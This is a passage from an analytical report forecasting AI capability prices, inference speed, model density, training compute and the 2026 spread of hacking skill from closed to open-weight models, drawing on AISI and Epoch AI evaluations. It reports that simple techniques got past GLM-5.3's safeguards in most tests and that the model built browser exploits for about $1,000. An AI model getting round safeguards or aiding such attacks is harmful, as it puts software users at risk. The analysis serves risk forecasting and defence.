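Ord and Denain are mostly describing different prices. A company that always wants the best model will keep paying for the newest skill, as Ord expects. Denain's estimate is the relevant one for an attacker who wants one particular skill and can wait for it to get cheaper. So even a persistent rise in the cost of the best models would protect potential victims only for a while.

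They disagree mainly about how long prices will keep falling, and Denain gives some reasons to expect a slowdown. A model below a certain size may never be a good agent, however well its developer trains it. Distilled models tend to be more brittle but do particularly well on benchmarks, which may make skills look cheaper than they are. Denain also concedes that Epoch AI's own 2025 estimates are poor evidence here, because they leave out reasoning models and some models may have trained on the test questions.

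The evidence on reinforcement learning is too limited to settle much. OpenAI's charts had no numbers on the horizontal axis. Denain cites another study, at a much smaller scale, in which a better training algorithm gave more than twice the improvement for the same increase in training.

### The frontier in November 2026

Artificial Analysis publishes a score and a cost per task for each model, so anyone can draw the current frontier. The table's figures come from the October launch of the index's fifth version (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and from the company's November pages on new models.

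| Model and reasoning setting | Score | Cost per task | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 65 | $26.54 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 | Yes |
| Muse Wonder, max | 44 | $6.95 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, max | 36 | $0.41 | No |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, max | 33 | $0.60 | No |
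| Muse Ember, max | 36 | $0.14 | Yes |

The newest cheap model is Meta's Muse Ember. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports that it scores eight points less than Meta's Muse Wonder for about a fiftieth of the cost per task. This comparison overstates Ember's advantage because Wonder was already poor value. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 11 points more than Wonder and costs less than a fifth as much. Along the frontier, moving from Ember to Sol adds 19 points for nine times the cost, while moving from Sol to Fable 5.2 adds ten points for 21 times the cost.

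Ember and Haiku have the same score and the same prices for input and output tokens, but Ember costs about a third as much per task. This is because it generates about a third as many output tokens and Meta gives a bigger discount on input the model has already processed. If no other model offered a score of 36 for less than Haiku's 41 cents, Ember's release cut the price of that score by almost two thirds in a day. At the average rates, that would have taken five and a half to eight months. The price of a fixed level of skill falls in jumps, so even a forecaster with the right average rate can easily be off by half a year.

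Models with the same overall score can also differ in specific skills. Ember scores higher than Haiku on command-line tasks (40.9% to 32.8%) but lower on a test of whether software maintainers would accept its code (27.2% to 34.9%). It also answers far fewer factual questions correctly. On a test of automating office work, Ember matches Wonder at 68.1%, so a buyer who needs only that skill can choose the cheaper model without losing performance. Forecasting the price of a harmful skill therefore requires prices from a test of that skill.

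At the time of the MIT study, in November 2025, open-weight models made up much of the low- and middle-priced frontier on GPQA-Diamond. In the October 2026 index, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, one of the two best open-weight models, costs four times as much per task as Ember and scores three points less. Meta offers Ember only through its own services, so it can cut off a customer who misuses it. An attacker who wants to avoid that would have to pay more for an open-weight model or accept a lower score.

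Positions on the frontier can change within months. In August 2026, Kaliaperumal found that other GPT-5.6 models dominated every setting of GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's middle model, and declared the middle tier dead. By late October, its successor, GPT-6.1 Terra, was the cheapest of the ten highest-scoring models, at 96 cents a task. Kaliaperumal also compared GPT-5.6 Luna, the budget model, with GPT-5.5, the flagship released 11 weeks earlier, whose tokens cost five times as much. Luna scored higher on 9 of 23 benchmarks, including 7 of the 10 that tested agents or professional work, but was much worse at recalling details from long documents.

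Snapshots like these are hard to join into a long price series because the tests keep changing. When Artificial Analysis moved to the fifth version of its index, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12, because the new tests are harder for open-weight models. The price of a score of 36 on this version can't be compared with the price of the same score on earlier versions.

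### How the trends do on later data

None of these studies has tested its trend against later data. Epoch AI, Erol and colleagues, and Gundlach and colleagues all fitted curves to prices they already had. Denain's FrontierMath example doesn't test the MIT result, because it covers mostly the same months and compares only one pair of models.

A rough check suggests that prices have not kept falling at Epoch AI's 40-fold yearly rate. Matching GPT-4's science score cost $0.12 per million tokens in December 2024, so at that rate it should have cost about a tenth of a cent by late March 2026. But the cheapest of the 318 models in Du's survey that month, regardless of quality, cost one cent per million input tokens. The trend's prediction was therefore too low by a factor of at least ten after 15 months. A fivefold yearly fall would have given about one and a half cents, which the survey doesn't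 rule out.

The MIT trend would be easy to test in the same way, by running GPQA-Diamond on models released since November 2025, finding the cheapest model at each score and comparing the prices with the fitted line. Until someone does this, the only guide to the trend's accuracy is the 90% interval for its yearly rate. For undominated models on science questions, that interval implies that a 20-fold fall takes between 1.2 and 3.3 years. The range is probably too narrow, because the regression treats its errors as independent, although the same model can appear several times at different prices and developers often copy one another's improvements.

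## AI, 2023 to 2026: speed, model size and training compute

Speed, model size and training compute need trends of their own. A forecaster who knows when a score of 75% will cost $1 a task still doesn't know whether the model will finish within 20 minutes or fit on an attacker's own computer. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, matters because it limits how many developers can build one with a given skill.

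### Why fast answers cost more

A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the graphics processor (GPU) has to read the model's parameters from memory. One reading can serve many customers, so companies process requests in batches. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out the best batch size. If each parameter takes up *p* bytes, and the GPU performs *C* operations and reads *B* bytes a second, reading and calculating take equal time when the batch contains

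*b* = *pC* / 2*B*

requests. For Nvidia's H100 and two-byte parameters, that is about 300. Up to that size, extra customers cost almost nothing and don't slow each other down. Beyond it, everyone waits longer and the cost per token stops falling.

On a single GPU, then, a company with enough customers has no reason to choose a smaller batch. The conflict between speed and cost appears when it wants to generate text faster than one GPU can read the parameters. It has to split the model across several GPUs, which exchange results four times in each of the model's layers. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters in 80 layers, the simplest multi-GPU version of Erdil's model gives

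time per token = 42.4/*N* + 0.64(√*N* − 1) milliseconds

where *N* is the number of GPUs. The first term is the time spent reading parameters and the second is the delay from communication. With a batch of about 300, the formula gives this curve:

| GPUs sharing the model | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per token, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 155 | 1.2 |
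| 16 | 219 | 1.7 |
| 26 | 234 | 2.6 |

Beyond 26 GPUs, the extra delay outweighs the saving in reading time, and the model gets slower however much the company spends.

Erdil warns that this curve is too gentle, because it assumes the GPUs can exchange any amount of data at once, when the amount they exchange grows with the batch. A company has to shrink the batch to reach high speed, and each GPU then produces fewer tokens for the same hourly cost. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report a measurement from August 2026 in which raising each user's speed from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200, making each token about 30 times as expensive.

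Long inputs make batching less useful. The GPU keeps a separate record of each customer's text and rereads it for every new token, so customers can't share that work. Erdil calculates that with 100,000 tokens of input, reading this record alone costs about $6 per million output tokens for Mistral Large 2, almost regardless of batch size. DeepSeek-V3 stores its record in about a sixth of the space. This cost is especially high for agents because they accumulate long histories of what they have tried. The median input is 140,000 tokens in the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis is adopting as a new test.

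### What a fast mode costs

Some companies now sell the same model at two speeds. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reported that it was 2.5 times faster and cost six times as much, at $150 per million output tokens instead of $25. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) explain in *InferenceX v2* that smaller batches are enough to account for both the speed and the price, without the new hardware that some users suspected.

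The premium has since fallen. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, fast mode for that model is up to 2.5 times faster and costs $80 per million output tokens, twice the standard $40. Anthropic's documentation, *Fast mode*, describes it as the same model configured to put speed before cost, so the quality doesn't change. Anthropic doesn't offer it on its cheaper Sonnet and Haiku models.

A forecaster can convert such a premium for speed into a delay. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price at fixed skill falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, the faster version would reach a given price about four or five months after the slower one if it costs twice as much, and 9 to 13 months after if it costs six times as much.

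In the invented example with four models, model A scores 80% but costs $20 and takes 30 minutes. If its developer sold a fast mode on the current terms, A would cost $40 in that mode and could finish in 12 minutes, within the 20-minute limit. The wait for its price to fall to $1 would rise from 1.3 years to 1.6 at the faster rate of decline, and from 1.9 to 2.3 at the slower one. At the February 2026 premium for fast mode, the wait would be 2.1 to 3 years.

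These dates assume that the model spends all its time generating text. An agent also waits for programs to run and for other computers to respond, and a fast mode doesn't shorten those waits. But newer models may need fewer tokens, which saves time as well as money. GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's score on FrontierMath with about an eighth of the output, so it would have finished sooner even if it generated each token much more slowly.

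### How the curve moves

The fall in Anthropic's premium is an imperfect measure of technical progress, because the premiums are for different models and the fall may partly reflect a change in profit margins. SemiAnalysis provides better evidence by repeatedly testing the same models on many kinds of chip and software.

Patel and colleagues compared Nvidia's Blackwell chips with the previous generation, Hopper, on a DeepSeek model. Blackwell produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar at 40 tokens a second for each user, and 65 times as many at 116 tokens a second. Hopper was presumably close to its top speed at the higher rate, and the cost per token rises steeply near that limit. The Blackwell systems also have fast connections between 72 GPUs instead of eight, which eases the communication problem in Erdil's model. Part of the gain comes from computing with less precise numbers.

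Erdil's estimate of the gain from earlier chips looks much smaller. Across the V100, A100 and H100, each new generation increased speed by about 25% at a fixed cost per token. But Erdil holds cost fixed, while Patel and colleagues hold speed fixed. Where the curve is steep, a small gain in speed at the same cost can also be a large cost saving at the same speed. At the average slope of SemiAnalysis' measured curve, however, a 25% gain in speed corresponds to a cost saving of only about 28%, so Blackwell seems to have moved the curve further than its predecessors did.

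Software also moves the frontier, but much less steadily. AMD nearly doubled the output of one of its chips at the same user speed in under two months, while Nvidia's H200 didn't improve in four months on a test where its software was already mature. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass, brings another gain. In Erdil's model, it doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at about the same cost. Patel and colleagues found that a related technique cut the cost of running DeepSeek R1 in one setting from 25 cents to 6 cents per million tokens.

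Improvements at one point on the curve don't always carry over to others. At 60 tokens a second for each user, a GPU in one of the 72-GPU systems produced nearly three times as much as a similar chip in an ordinary server. At 130 tokens a second, it had almost no advantage and cost more per token. The delay before a GPU starts each read of data also limits the top speed. SemiAnalysis reports that this delay hasn't improved at all, although GPUs read two to three times as much data per second with each generation. In August 2026 new software called TileRT reached 340 tokens a second on GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model, against a previous best of 181, by dedicating the eight GPUs that generated the text to one customer at a time.

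SemiAnalysis has measured how the curve moves for a fixed model, over periods of months and between two generations of chips. A frontier forecast needs the movement at a fixed level of skill, which also includes gains from better models. Nobody seems to have published a yearly rate for that, so a forecaster has to use a price trend and add an allowance for speed.

### The densing law

An attacker who runs a model privately needs one that fits on the available hardware. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how quickly models of a given ability have been shrinking. They define a model's capability density as

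density = effective parameters / actual parameters

The effective number of parameters is how many a reference model would need to get the same score. If a model with 4 billion parameters performs like a reference model with 8 billion, its density is 2.

To calculate a model's effective size, Xiao and colleagues trained small reference models with up to 0.8 billion parameters and fitted a curve that predicts their errors on the test answers from their size and amount of training data. They then used larger published models to help fit a second, S-shaped curve that converts those errors into test scores. Using both curves in reverse, they can work back from any model's test score to its errors, and from its errors to its effective size.

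They applied this to 29 open-weight models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, and growth sped up by 50% after ChatGPT's release. In one example, the 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM matched or beat the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model released four months earlier. The law later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the doubling time as about 3.5 months. At that rate, the model size needed for a fixed score falls almost 11-fold a year.

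The trend line fits closely, with an R² of 0.93, but a line through a rising series of records usually does, and the researchers didn't test it on held-out data. They trained their reference models on MiniCPM's data, and some of them also work for ModelBest, which helped to develop MiniCPM. Other developers' models also became denser, so the trend isn't limited to MiniCPM, but the exact rate depends on the reference models and the tests. Xiao and colleagues also found that pruned and distilled models were usually less dense than the originals, so shrinking an existing model doesn't reliably increase its density.

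*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* raises a more serious objection to the densing law. It tests factual knowledge in 100 open-weight models released since September 2023 and estimates how accuracy varies with size and release date. If the law applied to facts, accuracy at a fixed model size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. The estimated gain was about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Newer small models reason much better than older ones, but they don't seem to store more facts.

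Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the same division in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They estimated the score that the best 2% of models with 13 billion parameters reach. In the latest period, that score was about 94% on hard maths problems but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, a demanding exam across many subjects, where larger models kept a clear lead. A harmful skill that depends mainly on working through a problem should therefore appear in small models sooner than one that depends on remembering obscure facts. Looking facts up would narrow that gap, but an attacker who needs the model to work offline can't rely on it.

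### From the frontier to a gaming card

Developers rarely disclose the size of their best models, so the densing law can't be used to predict when a small model will match one of them. Epoch AI measured the lag directly, and its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best models' performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. Longterm Wiki reproduces the fuller version of the estimate, which is a lag of 6 to 12 months for models that run on a single RTX 5090, a gaming card that costs under $2,500. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of 5 to 22 months for open-weight models of any size.

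The estimate covers models with up to 40 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, the largest of these takes up 20 gigabytes, which fits in the card's 32. The lag is consistent with the densing law, under which the number of parameters needed for a given performance halves every 3.5 months. At that rate, a 40-billion-parameter model should match a 400-billion-parameter one after a little under a year.

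Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The results on factual knowledge support that warning. The best open-weight models of any size fell further behind when Artificial Analysis moved to harder tests in October 2026, which suggests that the lag may have grown since 2025.

Model size is less of an obstacle for an attacker willing to rent a computer. GLM-5's 744 billion parameters take up about 370 gigabytes at four bits each, which would fill a dozen gaming cards but fits on one server with eight H100s. At Erdil's price of $2 an hour for each GPU, RAND's amateur could rent that server for about 60 hours on a $1,000 budget. A consumer card mainly helps someone who already owns one or who doesn't want a rental company to be able to cut off access.

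Parameter counts are also becoming less reliable for predicting speed. GLM-5 uses only about 40 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs as much memory as a very large model but roughly as much computation per token as a much smaller one.

### Who can train a model with a given skill

Pilz and colleagues developed their access and performance effects to explain how training costs affect the spread of skills. They describe performance as

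*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *i* is the money a developer invests, *f*ₕ converts it into computing and *f*ₐ converts the computing into performance. Better chips improve *f*ₕ and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ. Either kind of progress lets a developer reach an old level for less money or a new level for the same money.

In their model, by the time a skill has spread from the richest developer to moderately funded companies and then to individuals, the richest developer has developed new skills that the others lack. In practice its lead may grow, because the biggest investors have also increased their budgets much faster than everyone else.

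A large developer can use its stronger model to find weaknesses in software before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. But this advantage shrinks if the skill has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can hardly do better. If a harmful skill were near its ceiling, defenders would have to rely on running more copies of their models, or on defence being easier than attack. Pilz and colleagues think some skills, particularly in biotechnology, may strongly favour the attacker.

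How quickly training gets cheaper is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that developers need about six times less computing each year to reach the same capability. Computing per dollar also improves by 39% a year, so the cost of reaching that capability falls about eightfold each year. At that rate, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would catch up in a little over two years. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the computing needed might fall 60-fold each year for developers repeating what others have already done, which would cut the lag to about one year.

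However, few attackers would train a model themselves. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a model's parameters lets everyone else use it without paying to train it. The important date for an attacker is when a developer that publishes its models can afford to train one with the relevant skill and decides to release it. Training compute helps predict when a developer can afford the training, but whether to release the model is a business or political decision.

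Training compute has also become a worse measure of total cost. A commenter on the forum post points out that reasoning models can use more compute on each answer without a matching increase in training compute. Two models trained with the same compute may therefore reach the same score at very different prices per task.

### The upper edge of scores

Zhang and colleagues provide one of the few tests of an AI frontier on later models. They ask what score a developer can expect to reach with a given training budget, once it has applied the usual refinements after the main training run. Average scores would be misleading, because many models make poor use of their computing, and the single best score might be a fluke. They therefore estimate the score that 98% of models with a given amount of training compute fall below. They fit this edge with an S-shaped curve:

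*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *L* / (1 + exp(−*a* − *bz*))

Here *z* is the logarithm of training compute, *y*₀ is the lowest score on the curve and *L* is the most that extra compute can add to that score. The curve resembles the log-odds curves in benchmark forecasts, but its ceiling can be below 100%.

The main data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results for thousands of open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the edge to each of the first three periods and checked what share of the next period's models fell below it. If the edge hadn't moved, 98% should have fallen below it. The share was within two percentage points of that on four of the six tasks: GPQA (science), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), BBH (mixed reasoning) and MUSR (reasoning about stories). The edge moved for maths and, to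 a lesser extent, for following instructions.

An error of two points is less impressive than it sounds. The observed proportion can't be more than two points above the expected one, because it would then exceed 100%, and if it is two points below, twice as many models as expected have beaten the edge. Across all six tasks, the curve had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a constant that ignored training compute. Each test looked only about three months ahead and stayed within the range of compute already in the data, so the tests didn't check predictions for larger models.

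In a second, more convincing test, Zhang and colleagues evaluated another 2,400 models released between April 2024 and March 2026, up to a year after the leaderboard closed. The old edge still lay above the best scores on most tasks, and the main exceptions were again in maths. The maths edge rose mostly for models trained with a lot of compute, with little sign of improvement for those trained with little. This is consistent with the high maths scores of 13-billion-parameter models, because a small model can be trained with a lot of compute. Training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of what GPT-4 used.

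With that much compute, the estimated edge is 54% for the hard maths problems and 42% for GPQA. A stable edge on GPQA seems to conflict with Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. The leaderboard's scoring method probably explains much of the difference. On the four stable tasks, it checks which listed answer the model assigns the highest probability, so the model can't reason at length first. On the two tasks where the edge moved, the model writes out its answer. The stable edges may therefore show that training compute limits what a model can answer immediately, while better training keeps improving what it can work out.

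Breaking into a computer takes many steps of reasoning, so the edge for that skill is more likely to move, as the one for maths did. A forecaster would then have to refit the curve regularly with results from new models. This needn't take much testing. By choosing the models most informative about the curve, Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same edges with about 20% of the full testing budget, and with only 5% on GPQA and MUSR.

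## Cyber capability in 2026: how soon it became cheap and open

In April 2026 the two AI models best at hacking were both closed, and their developers controlled who could use them. By November anyone could download a model that did about as well on AISI's tests as a leading closed model from June. AISI and others measured the lag between closed and open models at several points during the year, and recorded some of the prices. There is much less evidence about how much harm followed.

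### The jump in April

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders of important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. AISI tested it on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed the network in 3 of 10 runs, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did so in 2 of 10. No model before Mythos Preview had completed it. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that in mid-May AISI published better results for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

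Claude Mythos 5 followed in June, but Epoch AI described it as only a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI also reported that sceptics of the alarm over Mythos Preview had pointed out that GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of tests and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. Their point is fair but limited, because OpenAI can monitor GPT-5.5's users and cut them off, whereas nobody can do that to an attacker who runs a model on private hardware.

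### What AISI compared in July

In July, AISI published its first estimate of the open-weight lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested two models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and looked for the closed models with the most similar results.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
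| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | more than 7 months |

AISI's headline figure for the lag between closed and open models is 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The last row of the table falls outside that range, because V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best closed models at hacking even then.

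AISI used 70 of its narrow tasks, which each test a single skill, so it could compare the results with older ones. It rates 18 as suitable for someone technical who knows little about security, 25 for an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with the usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels, so it wasn't relatively weaker on the hard tasks, although only eight were at expert level. AISI also repeated the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, and the closed models with the closest scores were the same.

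On the network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. A better scaffold might fix the second problem, and AISI did not try to maximize the open models' performance, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

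### What a cyber task costs

The same study gives prices, which most tests of hacking skill leave out.

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 | 2.5 |
| A narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5, $12.50 | V4-Pro, $0.28 | 45 |
| 100 million tokens on a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $85 | GLM-5.2, about $46 | 1.8 |
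| 100 million tokens on a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $85 | V4-Pro, $1.19 | 71 |

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* rounds the task prices and lists them together, including V4-Pro's 28 cents and Opus 4.6's $15, but AISI did not compare those two prices. It priced each pair of models on the tasks that both solved every time, so the two rows for narrow tasks cover different sets of tasks. It also gives no separate prices for the four skill levels. Tasks that both models always solve are presumably the easier ones, so the saving on a hard task could be much smaller.

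Even so, the difference matters to an attacker on a small budget. With $1,000 to spend, RAND's amateur could have paid for 80 of these tasks on Opus 4.5 or about 3,600 on V4-Pro.

A low price per run helps less on the simulated network. The amateur could afford 840 runs with V4-Pro, but hundreds of extra runs won't help if the model nearly always gets stuck at the same step. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the security company XBOW found several cheaper models had recently got past this problem. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, said that six months earlier an open-source model would "just get lost" in a long, complex task. By August, cheaper models could stay on track, so giving them more time or more attempts sometimes let them outperform an expensive model. If Ziegler is right, the price of a complex attack can fall suddenly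 once a cheap model becomes good enough for repeated attempts to succeed.

AISI's prices are the ones developers advertise for their own services, although AISI ran the open models through other providers and warns that real costs may vary. DeepSeek can watch and ban an attacker who pays it 28 cents a task. Running the model privately avoids that, but the attacker then has to pay for hardware, and few private users can keep it busy enough to match a large company's cost per token. The study therefore shows that the skill was cheap and the model was open, but it doesn't give the price of using the skill unobserved.

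### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the network in one of ten runs, a little over three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

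The milestone rests on that one run. A model that succeeds a tenth of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, so with slightly worse luck the milestone would have been reached by a later model. The assessment's other test, ExploitBench, shows a wider gap between open and closed models. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, but Kimi K3 never achieved full control, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

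GLM-5.3 came out in August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai spent two weeks on safety evaluation with vetted security partners before releasing the weights. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the simulated tests but failed against the safeguarded Claude models they tried. Fasano and colleagues are not neutral, because they work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its own models closed. But CAISI had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the model too.

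In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimated the lag using an index that combines several cyber benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scores 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scores 165, and the leaders in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both score 171. On this index, no open-weight model had caught up with Mythos Preview six months after its launch. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

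### Working exploits for $1,000

Benchmarks use prepared targets, but Epoch AI's researchers tested GLM-5.3 on a real browser, Firefox, in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla publishes Firefox's security fixes in its source code before the updated browser reaches users. The researchers wanted to know whether an open model could use that interval to build a working attack, and what it would cost.

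GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox tested, for roughly $1,000 of computing each. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, a German account of the study, says that these were all the versions current between 17 September and 26 October, and that the model needed no help after its first instruction. If a victim merely visited a web page, the attacker could read files on their computer. A Russian account, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), gives the time as 12 to 48 hours per attack. Versions stayed current for about a week on average, so an attacker would usually have had several days left to use the result.

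These figures are just within the limits of RAND's lowest class of attacker, an amateur with several days and up to $1,000. They are also about 160 times GLM-5.2's price for one of AISI's easier tasks, so the price of cyber skill varies even among closely related models.

Two details make the result less general. According to the Russian account, all six attacks also depended on the same unpublished flaw, which the model found afresh each time, so the six successes are not independent tests, and the published fixes were not enough by themselves. Mozilla closed the flaw in Firefox 159 after Epoch AI reported it. The researchers also tried a similar attack on Chrome and failed after spending about $100,000, which a criminal syndicate could afford but which is about ten times the budget of RAND's lone professional.

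Closed models had already shown the same kind of skill. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes, and 8 more from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, for which it had no source code. These success rates aren't comparable with GLM-5.3's, because Anthropic counted individual fixes, while GLM-5.3 could choose among all the fixes for each version. GLM-5.3 added a price for this work and weights that an attacker could download. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) argue in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that the delay before users get an update matters more as models improve.

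### Kimi K3.1 Pro in December

Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more computing spent on the later stages of training, and promises the weights by 4 November. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company reduced the hacking data before releasing the weights.

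AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports tests of both models on three new simulated networks with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, which no open-weight model had done before. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has "broadly held", and that open models have become more skilled. In July, it had warned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat the April jump.

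An open model of this size is still expensive to run privately. Moonshot says Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the three-trillion-parameter class. At four bits each, that many parameters need about 1,500 gigabytes of memory, which takes three servers with eight H100 chips each. At Erdil's price of $2 an hour per chip, the amateur's $1,000 would pay for about 21 hours. Most people will use the model through a company that hosts it, as they would a closed model. However, they can choose among hosts, and some hosts will be less careful than others.

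### Why the estimates of the lag differ

| Estimate | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 months to its release, 5 to its weights |

Lee and Barry's figure looks longer than AISI's largely because they seem to have counted to the middle of October, six to seven months after closed models had similar scores in March or April. But Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August. AISI counts between release dates, which makes the lag about four to five months.

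The interval between releases measures how long defenders had before the open model arrived. The interval up to the present measures how far behind the best open model is now, and it grows daily until someone releases a better one. Just before a new open model comes out, the second interval can be months longer than the first, even though the models haven't changed.

A model's weights can also come out weeks after its hosted version. Kimi K3.1 Pro was on sale in October, but Moonshot didn't release the weights until November and could still have withdrawn the model before then.

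The estimated lag also depends on which closed model is used for comparison, particularly after a jump in capability. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had done slightly worse and matched Mythos Preview instead, its lag at release would have been about six months rather than four.

The measured lag for a single model also depends on the test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow tasks and nearly seven on the long network attack. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, which measured hacking skill by time horizon, put open models about 5.7 months behind. For AI skills in general, the lag is usually shorter. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average of four months between January and May 2026, and an October 2025 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*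 was about three. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in early December and another open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. An estimate of the lag has to follow the best open model, because another good one can be nearly twice as far behind.

The Decoder suggests why open models might be further behind on hacking than on other skills. Distillation is a cheap way to improve a model, but Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers to them would be scarce in the training data. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why Kimi K3 did well on ordinary benchmarks but failed to take full control in ExploitBench. If the filters did slow Moonshot down, they didn't do so for long, since AISI reported much stronger results for Kimi K3's successor less than five months after K3's release.

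### Attacks in the autumn

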